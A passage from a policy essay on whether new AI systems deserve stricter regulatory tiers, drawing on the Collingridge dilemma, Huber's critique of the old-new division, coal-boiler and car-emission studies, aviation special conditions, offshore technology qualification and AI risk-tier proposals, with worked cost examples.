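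Croy doubts that anyone can follow this advice at the stage when it matters most. Flexibility costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars or the damage it would prevent. Croy also points out that Collingridge never explains when a technology counts as new. The electric car of 1990 was new in one sense, but people could predict its effects far better than those of the car in 1908.

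Experience since 1980 gives some support to Croy's second point. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that regulators have often managed new technologies well when the harm works through a familiar mechanism. If a factory's new process emits a known pollutant, regulators already understand what the pollutant does and how to limit it. The article places technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities among the hardest to manage. General-purpose AI models fit that description well. The bank's loan scorer fits it less well, because regulators have dealt with its most obvious harm, refusing sound borrowers, for decades.

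### Giving more weight to the worst case

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) applies the Collingridge dilemma to AI. The title uses Nassim Taleb's term for rare events with extreme effects that look predictable only in hindsight. Kolt is concerned about society-wide harm, such as an attack through AI systems that control aviation. Compensation afterwards cannot repair such harm. Acting early may also be cheaper, and it leaves governments free to choose a different policy later.

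Kolt therefore wants regulators to give more weight to worst-case outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. But Kolt rejects the precautionary principle, arguing that it neglects what society loses by not using a technology. Kolt finds more promise in maximin, a rule under which regulators, in Sunstein's words, "choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome." Sunstein reserves this rule for special situations, particularly those where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

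The example in the table shows why that restriction matters. The worst result of testing first is −2, because the product may turn out to be harmful after the developer has paid for the test. The worst result of never releasing the product is 0. Under maximin, the regulator would therefore ban the product without testing it, and society would give up an expected gain of 7. Giving extra weight to the worst case, as Kolt's own principle requires, need not lead to such a ban. It could support strict duties for a small group of potentially catastrophic systems, while giving little reason to add requirements for a new spam filter.

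### Capabilities that nobody expected

The argument that most directly links danger to new AI models is the "unexpected capabilities problem" described in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). A model's overall performance usually improved smoothly as developers used more computing power and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, seemed to appear suddenly. Developers could not test for everything, because the number of tasks a general model might perform is practically unlimited.

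"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, considers it prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to need regulation. A risk assessment would then determine whether the developer could release the model freely, with safeguards or not at all. This resembles a provisional tier, where a model starts under strict rules because it is new and at the frontier. The paper also suggests that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one generation to the next.

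Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that researchers disagreed about the sudden jumps. In May 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets steadily better at getting each digit right can appear to learn arithmetic suddenly.

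Later research supports parts of both views. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews studies in which performance on particular tasks followed simple trends under controlled conditions, but notes that these trends often break in realistic settings. Further training after the main run can also bring out hidden abilities, so models that used similar amounts of computing power may differ widely. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) presents a method for predicting when a skill will appear during training. It raised no false alarms in 18 training runs deliberately set up to prevent the skill from developing. This is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. A forecaster also has to know which skill to look for.

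People also find new abilities in models after release, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on sudden jumps. Users discovered that models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step, and developers gave existing models search engines and other tools. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. These discoveries are a good reason to distrust a short track record, but they also weaken the case for trusting a long one, because an old model with a new tool can do things its record doesn't cover.

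### When the argument holds

A stricter tier for a new system is justified if four conditions hold:

- **The worst plausible harm is severe and hard to reverse.** If someone can notice the harm early and stop it cheaply, releasing the system and watching it can be better than holding it back.
- **The available evidence leaves that harm open.** Tests and comparisons with similar systems may already have narrowed the uncertainty enough.
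- **The stricter duties do some good.** They must reduce the harm or produce the missing evidence, and the benefit must outweigh the costs, including any delay to products that are safer than existing ones.
- **The tier is provisional.** A case based on missing evidence loses its force when the evidence arrives.

The bank's loan scorer probably doesn't meet the first condition, as long as the bank checks the scorer's refusals and can correct them. A much more capable model with freely downloadable weights could meet it, because nobody can recall the copies. Weights can also spread this way when the developer limits access. Anderljung and colleagues recount that Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and users posted them on several websites within a week.

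The provisional period could be short for some harms and long for others. Kolt notes that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months. If each of them had used it once, independently and without harm, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the rate of harm per use at 3 in 100 million. But this calculation works only for harms that appear immediately and that somebody records. If the concern is that children learn less when they rely on a chatbot, even a billion conversations in the first month would reveal little, and the regulator would have to follow the children for years.

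An old system can also meet all four conditions if nobody has monitored it and its failure could do permanent damage. A law based only on newness would leave that system in the lower tier.

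## The case that novelty is a bias

Critics of stricter rules for new technology argue that such rules protect old technology, which may be more dangerous. If a new product would replace a more harmful one, a regulator that delays it prolongs the harm from the old one. Huber (1983) made the classic version of this argument, about American health and safety law, in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*.

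### Screening and standard setting

Peter Huber, a lawyer and engineer, observed that Congress had created two ways of regulating hazards. Screening requires a company to get permission before it sells a product or opens a plant, while standard setting lets it operate until a regulator orders it to do better. Congress mostly used screening for new risks and standard setting for old ones, a pattern Huber called the old-new division. Regulators screened aircraft, nuclear power plants and new pesticides, but set standards for cars and coal burning and left most old pesticides alone.

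Individual laws also treated the new differently from the old. A new food additive needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but natural foods did not, nor did substances that scientists had generally recognised as safe in the late 1950s.

| | Screening | Standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first | The company | The regulator |
| What someone must prove | The company: that the product is acceptably safe | The regulator: that the risk is significant |
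| Who pays for the evidence | The company | The regulator |
| Who gains from delay | Makers of competing old products | The company that would have to comply |
| Whether the law limits costs to industry | Rarely | Almost always |

These differences matter most when the evidence is poor. In 1980, the Supreme Court rejected a workplace limit on benzene because OSHA had not shown a significant risk. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse a new additive because it doesn't know whether the additive is safe. So when a product's risks are unknown, regulators can keep it off the market if it is new, but may be unable to restrict it if it is already in use.

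Screening also keeps some products off the market without a regulator ever rejecting them. In Huber's example, a pesticide maker expects to earn $19 million from a product but would have to spend $20 million on tests, so it never applies, even if the pesticide is safe. High testing costs favour products with large markets, such as pesticides that kill many kinds of insect. An expensive assessment for every new AI system could similarly deter a firm from building a loan scorer for a few small credit unions.

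### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, one of Huber's clearest examples, directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to screen new chemicals but only to set standards for those already in use. Companies could keep selling existing chemicals without showing they were safe. The EPA tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate.

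Congress reformed the law in 2016. The EPA now has to evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority, and it decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. In 2024, it used these powers to ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported into the US.

The reform also made screening of new chemicals stricter. Before, a company could usually start making a new chemical if the EPA did not act within 90 days. Now the agency must first reach a decision on the chemical's risk. Congress narrowed the gap between the rules for old and new chemicals mainly by demanding more of old ones. Some of the gap remains, because an existing chemical usually stays on the market during its evaluation, while a new one has to wait.

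### Why legislatures do this

Regulators may treat new hazards more strictly than old ones because they know less about the new ones. Huber doubted this explanation because regulators also lack information about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. That is a good reason to investigate old hazards, but it doesn't show that regulators know as much about new ones.

Huber's own explanation was political. Restricting an old product hurts companies that can organise against the rule and consumers who are used to the product. Blocking a new one mainly hurts people who would have benefited from it, and they usually don't know what they have lost. Huber's example was patients who went without a uniquely effective drug for years after other countries had approved it.

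*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) adds that established firms may want strict rules for newcomers because the rules keep out competitors. The paper also gives two reasons for treating new plants differently that are more respectable. Building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one, and changing the rules for existing plants can seem unfair. Neither reason depends on the new plant being more dangerous or less well understood.

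### What a delay can cost

Suppose an old product kills 10 people a year per million users, and a new one that would replace it kills 4 if it works as designed. Delaying the new product by two years would mean 12 more deaths per million users.

A supporter of the delay can reply that the new product might not work as designed. If there is a 2% chance that it kills 500 people a year instead of 4, its expected toll is

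0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 500 ≈ 13.9

The new product is now worse than the old one on average, although it is 98% likely to be better. The two products are equally good on average when the chance of the bad outcome is about 1.2%.

An expected toll of 13.9 does not by itself justify a two-year delay, because the regulator may be able to learn which kind of product it is dealing with. The table assumes that a test or a year of general use always reveals this, and that the regulator then acts on the result.

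| Choice | Expected deaths in year 1 | Expected deaths in year 2 | Total per million users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release now and never withdraw | 13.9 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Release now and withdraw after a year if harmful | 13.9 | 4.1 | 18.0 |
| Test for one year, then release if safe | 10 | 4.1 | 14.1 |
| Test for two years, then release if safe | 10 | 10 | 20.0 |

A one-year test is the best choice here, but a two-year test is worse than releasing the product immediately and withdrawing it if it proves harmful. Huber's point about delay therefore applies even when the new product might be very dangerous, as long as somebody can detect the danger and stop the harm.

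In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that supporters of precaution often overlook the harm done by the old product. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain, and they overlook how others will respond to a rule. For example, the head of the EPA worried that a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water would force some water companies to close, and that their customers might then dig private wells containing even more arsenic. Sunstein objects to considering the risks of one option while ignoring those of the alternatives, but not to acting on uncertain evidence.

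The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that societies learn what is safe largely through trial and error, so a regulator who demands proof of safety before any trial may prevent people from ever getting that proof. A trial can also be much smaller than a full release. In a one-year trial of the new product with 10,000 users, about five would die if it was the dangerous kind, and probably none if it worked as designed. The chance of seeing no deaths from the dangerous kind would be less than 1%.

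The small trial works because the deaths in this example are spread evenly among users. It would reveal much less if the 500 deaths came from one rare accident, or if the harm took ten years to appear.

### Stricter rules for new cars and power plants

Economists have tested whether strict rules for new equipment keep old equipment in use. In theory, a rule that makes new machines more expensive gives owners a reason to keep repairing old ones. If the old machines pollute more, total pollution can rise for a time.

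The economist Howard Gruenspecht studied this effect in the American exhaust standards for cars built from 1981. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht estimated that the standards reduced new-car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Because drivers kept older cars longer, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions were lower from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower than expected without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15% lower.

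The effect can last much longer with power plants. In 1977, Congress created New Source Review, which required new coal boilers to have costly sulphur controls but exempted existing ones unless their owners substantially modified them. According to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022), lawmakers expected the old boilers to close after about 30 years of service. More than 40% of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still running in 2018.

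*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), a later version of that study, estimates that the exemption reduced an old boiler's chance of closing in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. The exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The resulting sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year. That damage estimate is much less certain than the finding that old boilers stayed open, since the 2022 version put it at up to $65 billion.

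Other studies also support the effect on plant age more clearly than the effect on pollution. One study reviewed by Stavins found that regulation increased the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but that the plants' age mostly had no significant effect on their emissions. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that stricter enforcement led owners to invest less in plants that risked losing their exemption, but found no discernible effect on emissions.

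Strict rules for new products can still be worth having. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, found that pollution per mile from new American cars had fallen by more than 99% since the 1960s, and that exhaust standards caused at least half of the fall. The benefits of the standards introduced in the 2000s were 10 to 15 times their costs. They also confirm in a model that such standards keep old cars on the road, and estimate that higher registration fees for the dirtiest vehicles would bring large additional gains. In this case, the best response to the bias was to keep the standards for new cars and regulate old cars more.

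None of these studies directly tests the case for caution about unfamiliar technology. A coal boiler built in 1980 was new, but engineers had decades of experience with coal boilers. The studies show that extra costs for new equipment can keep old equipment in use longer, but not whether the extra protection is worth it when the new equipment might fail in unknown ways.

They are more directly relevant to the transitional rule in the EU's AI Act, which, like New Source Review, exempts existing systems until their owners significantly change them. A private bank with an exempt loan scorer therefore has a reason to keep it and put off improvements that would end the exemption. Stavins expects such effects to be strongest for long-lasting equipment. Most AI models don't last as long as a coal boiler, but the bank in the running example has used its formula for fifteen years.

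### A rule against discrimination

In *Lessons for New Technologies* (2008), Marchant argues that the bias Huber described had worsened, and lists AI among the technologies at risk from it. One of his main examples is food irradiation, which kills bacteria that cause food poisoning. Health agencies consider it safe, but US law requires a label on irradiated food, which discourages people from buying it.

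Marchant proposes a legal principle of non-discrimination that would bar regulators from treating a product more strictly because of how a company made it, unless clear evidence showed that the method made the product significantly more likely to be dangerous. Under it, the bank's language model and its old formula would be in the same tier if their estimated risks were equal.

The principle works well when regulators have good evidence about both products. When they lack evidence about the new one, the principle favours it, because the regulator has to prove that the new method is more dangerous. Supporters of precaution would put the burden of proof on the developer instead.

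Regulators could also end unequal treatment by extending the stricter rules to older systems that are equally risky. *Is Nature Good?*, a review in The New Republic, considers a similar complaint about modified foods. It says that regulating only one of two equally risky products may be arbitrary, but can still be better than regulating neither.

Marchant suggests a voluntary government certificate for companies that test their products for safety and monitor them after sale. The certificate would give the public some of the reassurance it wants about new products without putting all of them under stricter rules.

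### AI as normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make related arguments about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They reject the idea that AI is so different from earlier technologies that governments need exceptional powers over it. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

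Part of their case resembles Wildavsky's. They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so many faults should appear while the stakes are low. They also argue that nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They think governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such disputed estimates.

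If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about probabilities, the earlier calculation cannot settle whether to release a potentially catastrophic system. In that calculation, the new product was worse than the old one at a 2% chance of the bad outcome, but would have been clearly better at 0.2%. Not knowing the probability is as much a problem for someone who wants to release the system as for someone who wants to wait. They resolve it by requiring the government to justify a restriction, which is close to what Huber called standard setting.

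The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) favours investing in resilience, which means preparing to limit harm when it happens. Its proposals include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better defences against cyberattacks. It replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new capabilities justify extraordinary rules, including limits on what companies may release.

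Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but say it needs a stronger justification than other rules, especially when less restrictive measures are available. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a new model would not keep its capabilities from attackers for long. They consider voluntary testing before release a relatively mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. Their position therefore allows novelty to trigger extra scrutiny, but probably not to justify a stricter tier by itself.

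Resilience works only if defenders use the time they have well. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws with AI, important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing to also reach schools, hospitals and power grids, many of which are poorly defended, and they say governments still have a lot to do.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If organisations give powerful systems important work within months, faults will have less time to appear in minor tasks first. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves acknowledge that an attacker can misuse a model before organisations adopt it.

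Other critics object to precaution in AI law more directly. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) traces the EU's AI Act to the precautionary principle and argues that its methods suit older AI models better than large language models. It favours rules for specific applications over general ones. The objection to general rules has less force against the Act's list of high-risk uses, which is already organised by application.

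### Does AI replace something riskier?

Huber's argument is strongest when a new product replaces a more dangerous one. He wrote that new technologies were "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace", but supported the claim with examples rather than a systematic count. Gillette and Krier point out in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* (1990) that comparisons like Huber's measure safety by expected deaths and illness, while the public may also care about other aspects of a risk.

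A new product can also attract people who would not have used the old one. In the earlier example, the new product kills 4 people per million users when it works as designed. If only 30% of those million users would otherwise have used the old product, it would have killed 3 of them, so the new product adds one death. The new product saves lives on balance only if more than 40% of its users switch from the old one.

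The bank's language model is almost purely a replacement, because the bank would otherwise decide on the same applications with its old formula. The two systems have the same estimated error rate, so delaying the new one would not increase the expected number of wrongful refusals. The objection to a stricter tier would then be about wasted money and lost convenience. But if the language model made half as many mistakes as the formula, a delay covering a million decisions would cause 50 additional wrongful refusals.

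Many other AI systems both replace an old practice and add a new one. A medical chatbot may replace a doctor for one patient, a web search for another and no advice at all for a third. An app that makes fake nude images mostly makes an existing abuse easier and more common. A general-purpose model could replace error-prone office work and also help a novice build a weapon, and the office benefits would not make the weapon less dangerous. OpenAI's "net new" criterion addresses this by singling out harms that people could not have caused as easily with earlier tools.

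Huber wanted regulators to compare each new product with what it would replace. The law did not allow the FDA to approve the sweetener aspartame merely because it was safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. An AI regulator could make this comparison by requiring the bank to report how often its current formula refuses sound borrowers. If the bank has never checked, it cannot show that the language model is an improvement, and the regulator has as much reason to order tests of the old formula as of the new system.

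## The case for extra testing without a higher tier

A regulator can accept that the risk estimate for a new system is less reliable without treating the system as more dangerous. Under the middle position, novelty therefore triggers testing, and only the results can change the tier.

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013) that "technology" is rarely a good target for regulation, and that lawmakers should look at how well existing rules fit changed practices. This is a reason not to count newness when setting a system's risk tier. Bennett Moses's earlier article, *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), describes four ways in which rules can fail to fit. A new practice may need a rule that doesn't exist, leave people unsure how an old rule applies, fall wrongly inside or outside a rule's scope, or make a rule obsolete.

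Suppose a law requires banks to tell refused applicants the main reason for the refusal. With the old formula, the bank can work out the reason from the numbers. A language model may produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. Legislators could address this by setting a standard for explanations that every scoring system must meet. A stricter tier for new systems would miss old ones with the same fault and burden new ones whose decisions can be explained well.

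### When a test is worth its cost

A test is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. Decision theorists call the expected gain from better decisions the value of information. A regulator can calculate it by comparing the average outcome of the best choice made without the test with the average outcome of making the best choice after each possible result.

In an invented example, strict duties cost a bank €300,000 and halve the damage from wrongful refusals. The bank knows from long monitoring that its old formula will do €380,000 of damage. The new scorer has a 90% chance of doing €200,000 of damage and a 10% chance of doing €2 million, so its expected damage is also €380,000. The table adds the cost of the duties to the remaining damage.

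| System | Total cost in the ordinary tier | Total cost in the strict tier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old formula | €380,000 | €490,000 |
| New scorer, before testing | €380,000 | €490,000 |
| New scorer, if it is the good kind | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| New scorer, if it is the bad kind | €2,000,000 | €1,300,000 |

Without a test, both systems belong in the ordinary tier. Testing the old formula again is worth nothing, because the bank already knows the answer. A test that revealed which kind of scorer the new one is would lower its average cost to

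0.9 × €200,000 + 0.1 × €1,300,000 = €310,000

The test is therefore worth up to €70,000, although the two systems have the same estimated risk. This is the clearest argument for letting novelty trigger a test but not a higher tier.

If the test missed one in five bad scorers and wrongly failed one in ten good ones, its value would fall to €38,000. It would be worth nothing if a bad scorer did only €500,000 of damage, because strict duties would then cost more than they saved, whatever the test result.

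In the same example, strict duties should come first if the bad kind of scorer would do €10 million of damage. The new system's average damage would then rise to €1.18 million, and the strict tier would be cheaper from the start. The estimated risk, rather than novelty, would justify the tier. A test would still be worth up to €180,000, mostly because it would probably release a harmless system from the duties.

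Regulators rarely have such probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has them for an AI catastrophe. But a regulator can always ask a developer which test result would change the plan. A test only adds paperwork if no result would change it.

### New features on aircraft

US aviation law has treated novelty in roughly this way since the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs against written safety standards. When those standards are inadequate because a design has a "novel or unusual" feature, the FAA's *§ 21.16 Special conditions* requires the agency to write extra standards that give a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. A novel feature doesn't have to be safer than a familiar one, but the manufacturer has to show its safety in a different way. Each special condition applies to a particular aircraft design, according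 to the FAA's *What is a special condition?*

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has a similar rule with wider grounds. Under its *21.B.75 Special conditions*, unconventional use or a danger revealed by experience with similar products can also lead to special conditions. A familiar feature can therefore get the same treatment as a new one if its record is bad.

The Boeing 787 shows how narrow this kind of rule can be. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) classed the aircraft's high-capacity lithium-ion batteries as a novel feature and left the ordinary rules in force for its other batteries. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Type Certification Special Conditions 25-359-SC*, an appendix to an accident investigation, reproduces the nine conditions Boeing had to meet. One required the battery cells to stay at safe temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging, and not to explode if the charging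 or monitoring system failed.

Two of the batteries still failed in January 2013. One caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston, and nine days later another forced an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the American fleet until Boeing had changed the design. US investigators concluded that Boeing had not designed the battery to contain the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the FAA had missed this. The trigger for extra review worked, because the agency had picked out the right component years earlier, but the review that followed was inadequate.

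### Grading novelty offshore

Companies that certify ships and oil platforms have gone further and graded novelty. The Norwegian firm DNV, called DNV GL for some years, has the best-known method. Its current edition, DNV (2019), aims to make sure that engineers look for the relevant ways in which a technology could fail and plan tests for them. DNV GL's *Additive manufacturing* (2017), a guide to 3D-printed parts, reproduces the grid that engineers use to grade each part of a new system:

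| Experience with the application | Proven technology | Technology with limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1: no new uncertainties | 2: new uncertainties | 3: new challenges |
| Limited knowledge | 2: new uncertainties | 3: new challenges | 4: demanding new challenges |
| New | 3: new challenges | 4: demanding new challenges | 4: demanding new challenges |

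The whole process has six steps:

1. Engineers write down what the technology must do, and under what conditions.
2. They divide it into parts and grade each part on the grid.
3. For parts in categories 2 to 4, they list the possible failures and estimate how likely and how serious each would be.
4. They plan tests or analyses to deal with those risks, and say in advance what counts as a pass.
5. They carry out the plan.
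6. They compare the results with the requirements from the start, and then approve, redesign or abandon the technology.

Parts in category 1 go through ordinary design checks. DNV GL still recommends a simplified assessment of them, because a new part can affect familiar ones in unexpected ways. Engineers use the grade to choose which parts to examine more closely, then base their tests on how those parts could fail. *Recommended practice for qualification of new technology and barrier elements*, from the trade association Offshore Norge, grades novelty to "focus the effort where the related uncertainty is most significant."

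### A carbon capture plant in Oslo

Norway's carbon capture programme required its industrial partners to use DNV's method. In 2018, the energy company Fortum Oslo Varme chose a Shell process for its waste-burning plant in Oslo. The process removes carbon dioxide from the plant's exhaust using amines, chemicals that bind the gas. CCS Norway's *Developing Longship key lessons learned* describes what happened but doesn't give the process a grade.

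Shell's process already had a reference plant in Canada, so "limited field history" is a reasonable column. The Oslo exhaust had a different composition, and Norway had stricter emission limits, so the application fits "limited knowledge". Together, these ratings put the process in category 3. An engineer who considered waste burning a wholly new application would have chosen category 4, but either category leads to the next step.

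The main worry was that amines can break down into substances that may cause cancer and then escape into the air. Fortum Oslo Varme built a pilot plant to measure this with its own exhaust gas. According to Fortum's *Positive test results carbon capture and storage pilot Oslo*, the pilot began capturing carbon dioxide on 26 February 2019 and finished a 2,000-hour test on 31 May. Amine emissions were well below the target, and the plant could keep capturing more than 90% of the carbon dioxide. The company received its certificate in July, but the finding covered only the operating conditions and exhaust gas expected in Oslo.

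The pilot confirmed the plan, but it was still worth running because a failure would have changed the decision. CCS Norway advises companies to finish such tests before they commit to the investment, and notes that the programme had no fallback for the amine process. Heidelberg Materials required a pilot at a cement plant in Brevik even though another project had already qualified the supplier's technology. The exhaust gas there was also different, and testing ran for about 7,400 hours.

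DNV's method also requires that any experience engineers rely on be "documented, traceable and accessible" to the people doing the assessment, so years of unrecorded use would not count.

### Other ways to grade it

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) names four kinds of novelty in *New Technology Qualification* (2018): an existing design used beyond current limits, an existing design in a new application, a new design in an existing application, and a new design in a new application. The first kind is easy to overlook because the design looks familiar. An AI model with a standard architecture but ten times the training computation would be an example of it.

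*Risk Based Qualification of New Technology* (2020), from the French certification company Bureau Veritas, bases the amount of qualification work on the grade. Proven technology in similar conditions gets a grade of 0 and needs no special qualification. Grade 1 calls for engineering studies, grade 2 adds tests, and grade 3 calls for a combination of different tests. Proven technology moved to different conditions gets a grade of 1, so it receives a light review.

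Engineers then rate how critical each item is, from C1 to C5, by combining the likelihood and severity of failure. This separates novelty from danger in principle, but the guide's sample scale mixes them. It lists "new design" among the signs of the highest likelihood of failure and "proven reliable design" among the signs of the lowest. If a failure could kill one person, the lowest likelihood gives a rating of C2 and the highest gives C5. An engineer who chose the likelihood from newness alone would raise the item's criticality without any evidence about its failures. An AI regulator that tests a system because it is new could make the same mistake by also adding points for newness to the system's risk score.

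### Changes to a railway

European rail law applies a similar test to changes in a system already in use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires a company to decide whether a change that affects safety is "significant". Novelty is one of six factors it must consider, along with the worst credible result of a failure, complexity, whether it can monitor the change, whether it can reverse it, and what other recent changes it has made. Novelty includes what is new to the rail sector and what is new only to the company. If the change is significant, the company must carry out a formal risk assessment, and an independent body must review it. Otherwise, the company only has to record the reasons for its decision.

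Britain kept this method after leaving the EU. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024) suggests how to combine the six criteria. Novelty and complexity indicate how uncertain the outcome is, and the company weighs that uncertainty against the worst that could happen. If the answer is unclear, the company considers whether it could notice a problem and intervene in time. A novel change with trivial consequences can therefore avoid the full process.

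The criterion about recent changes would be useful for AI because a developer could update a model every month without any single update looking significant. Under the British guidance, a rail company considers a new change together with others made since its last full risk assessment, so many small changes can add up to a significant one.

The weakness is that the company proposing the change also judges its significance, and it has a reason to call the change routine. If it does so wrongly, the regulator may not find out until it checks the records.

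### Classifying AI models more than once

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest recent proposal for AI tiers. It defines the tiers by expected harm, such as a certain percentage chance of a certain number of deaths. Where nobody can estimate those numbers, it suggests using harm scenarios, and then capabilities if scenarios don't work either. It does not include novelty among the criteria for assigning a tier.

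A model would be classified several times. Before training, the developer forecasts the model's capabilities from the planned computing power, data and architecture, and gives it a preliminary tier. Some safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model, start immediately. The developer then tests the model at intervals during training, when the main training ends, and once more after the later training that shapes its behaviour, before deciding whether to release it.

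Classification can continue after release, because an existing model could become more dangerous if someone finds a new way around its safeguards, a group of attackers gains new skills, or software tools improve. An old model can then move up a tier when its circumstances change, which rules based only on newness don't allow. To save effort, Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping similar older models and testing a representative one.

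Uncertainty can still affect the tier. Caputo and colleagues want a safety buffer around each boundary, wider where measurements are less accurate and in the more dangerous tiers. Suppose the strict tier for loan scorers begins at 2 wrongful refusals per 10,000 decisions, and the regulator applies the buffer by comparing the top of each scorer's 95% interval with that threshold. The top of the old formula's interval is about 1.06, so it stays out of the strict tier. The new scorer has the same estimated error rate, but its interval reaches 5.6, so it goes into the strict tier. If it then makes 100,000 monitored decisions with ten wrongful refusals, the top of its interval falls to about 1.8 and it can leave the strict tier.

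A wide buffer therefore works like a provisional tier for new systems. Unlike a rule based on novelty, it also covers old systems with poor records, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

### What a review can cost

One objection is that a review can cost as much as a higher tier. DNV GL calls its own process "elaborate, detailed and expensive" and notes that costly testing discourages companies from using 3D-printed parts. The top bands on Bureau Veritas' scale are for reviews that cost more than €1 million or take more than 18 months. A review that expensive or slow could deter small developers, as in Huber's pesticide example.

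A law could limit the cost of extra testing by requiring a short screening first, for instance of 30 days, and allowing a longer review only if the regulator can name a result that would change the system's tier or safeguards. The law could limit the longer review to six months, unless the harm in question takes longer to appear. A test, including the delay it causes, should cost no more than the estimated value of the information it would provide, which is €70,000 in the loan example.

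Developers could also reuse evidence. CCS Norway's *Lessons Learned for future projects* (2021) expects later plants with similar exhaust gas to use the Oslo results "more or less directly". For AI, regulators would have to share findings and accept tests done elsewhere when the system and its use are similar enough. Otherwise, established firms with their own test results would have an advantage over newcomers. *Managing change* (Dacre and Lane, 2017) explains that the common European rail method is similarly meant to stop companies using safety as a "virtuous barrier" against competitors.

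### The power to delay release

Extra testing triggered by novelty may also achieve nothing if the developer can release the system before anyone has read the results, as under California's SB 53. In aviation, a manufacturer can't get a new design approved until it meets the special conditions set for it. The EU's medical expert panels also use novelty to help choose which high-risk devices to examine before sale.

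Offshore companies often test new technology because buyers and investors demand it. The buyer of an AI system may have less reason to demand testing when the harm would fall on other people, such as loan applicants. Caputo and colleagues warn that competition may push AI companies to cut corners, especially on the most advanced models. A regulator therefore needs the power to demand data, order outside tests and, for some systems, hold back release.

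That power needs a deadline. When an organisation consults a data-protection authority about a high risk under the GDPR, the authority normally has eight weeks to give advice and can take six more in complex cases. An AI law could use similar limits, but it would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses them, as the old US 90-day rule for new chemicals did.

If the regulator has not responded, whether a system can be released should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If the worst plausible harm is reversible, the developer should be allowed to release the system, perhaps to a limited number of users with monitoring. If the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, as with downloadable weights for a model that may help build weapons, release should wait for a decision. This hold is briefly as strict as a provisional tier, but the possible harm justifies it, and it should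 end when the regulator decides.

### How provisional status ends

Critics can also point out that temporary rules tend to last. Ten years after the 787 battery conditions, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) covered non-rechargeable lithium batteries on the 787-9. In 2026, the US Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* still treated such batteries as novel or unusual, this time on modified Boeing 757s. These are different batteries and aircraft, so no single product has been under temporary rules for nineteen years. But the FAA judges novelty against the technology its standards were written for, so a familiar technology can remain "novel" until the agency updates them.

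An AI law could avoid this by judging novelty against recorded experience and requiring the regulator to write a general standard after several similar reviews. It could also make any extra duties expire after a year unless the regulator publishes a reason to keep them. To extend them, the regulator should have to name the missing evidence and set a new end date.

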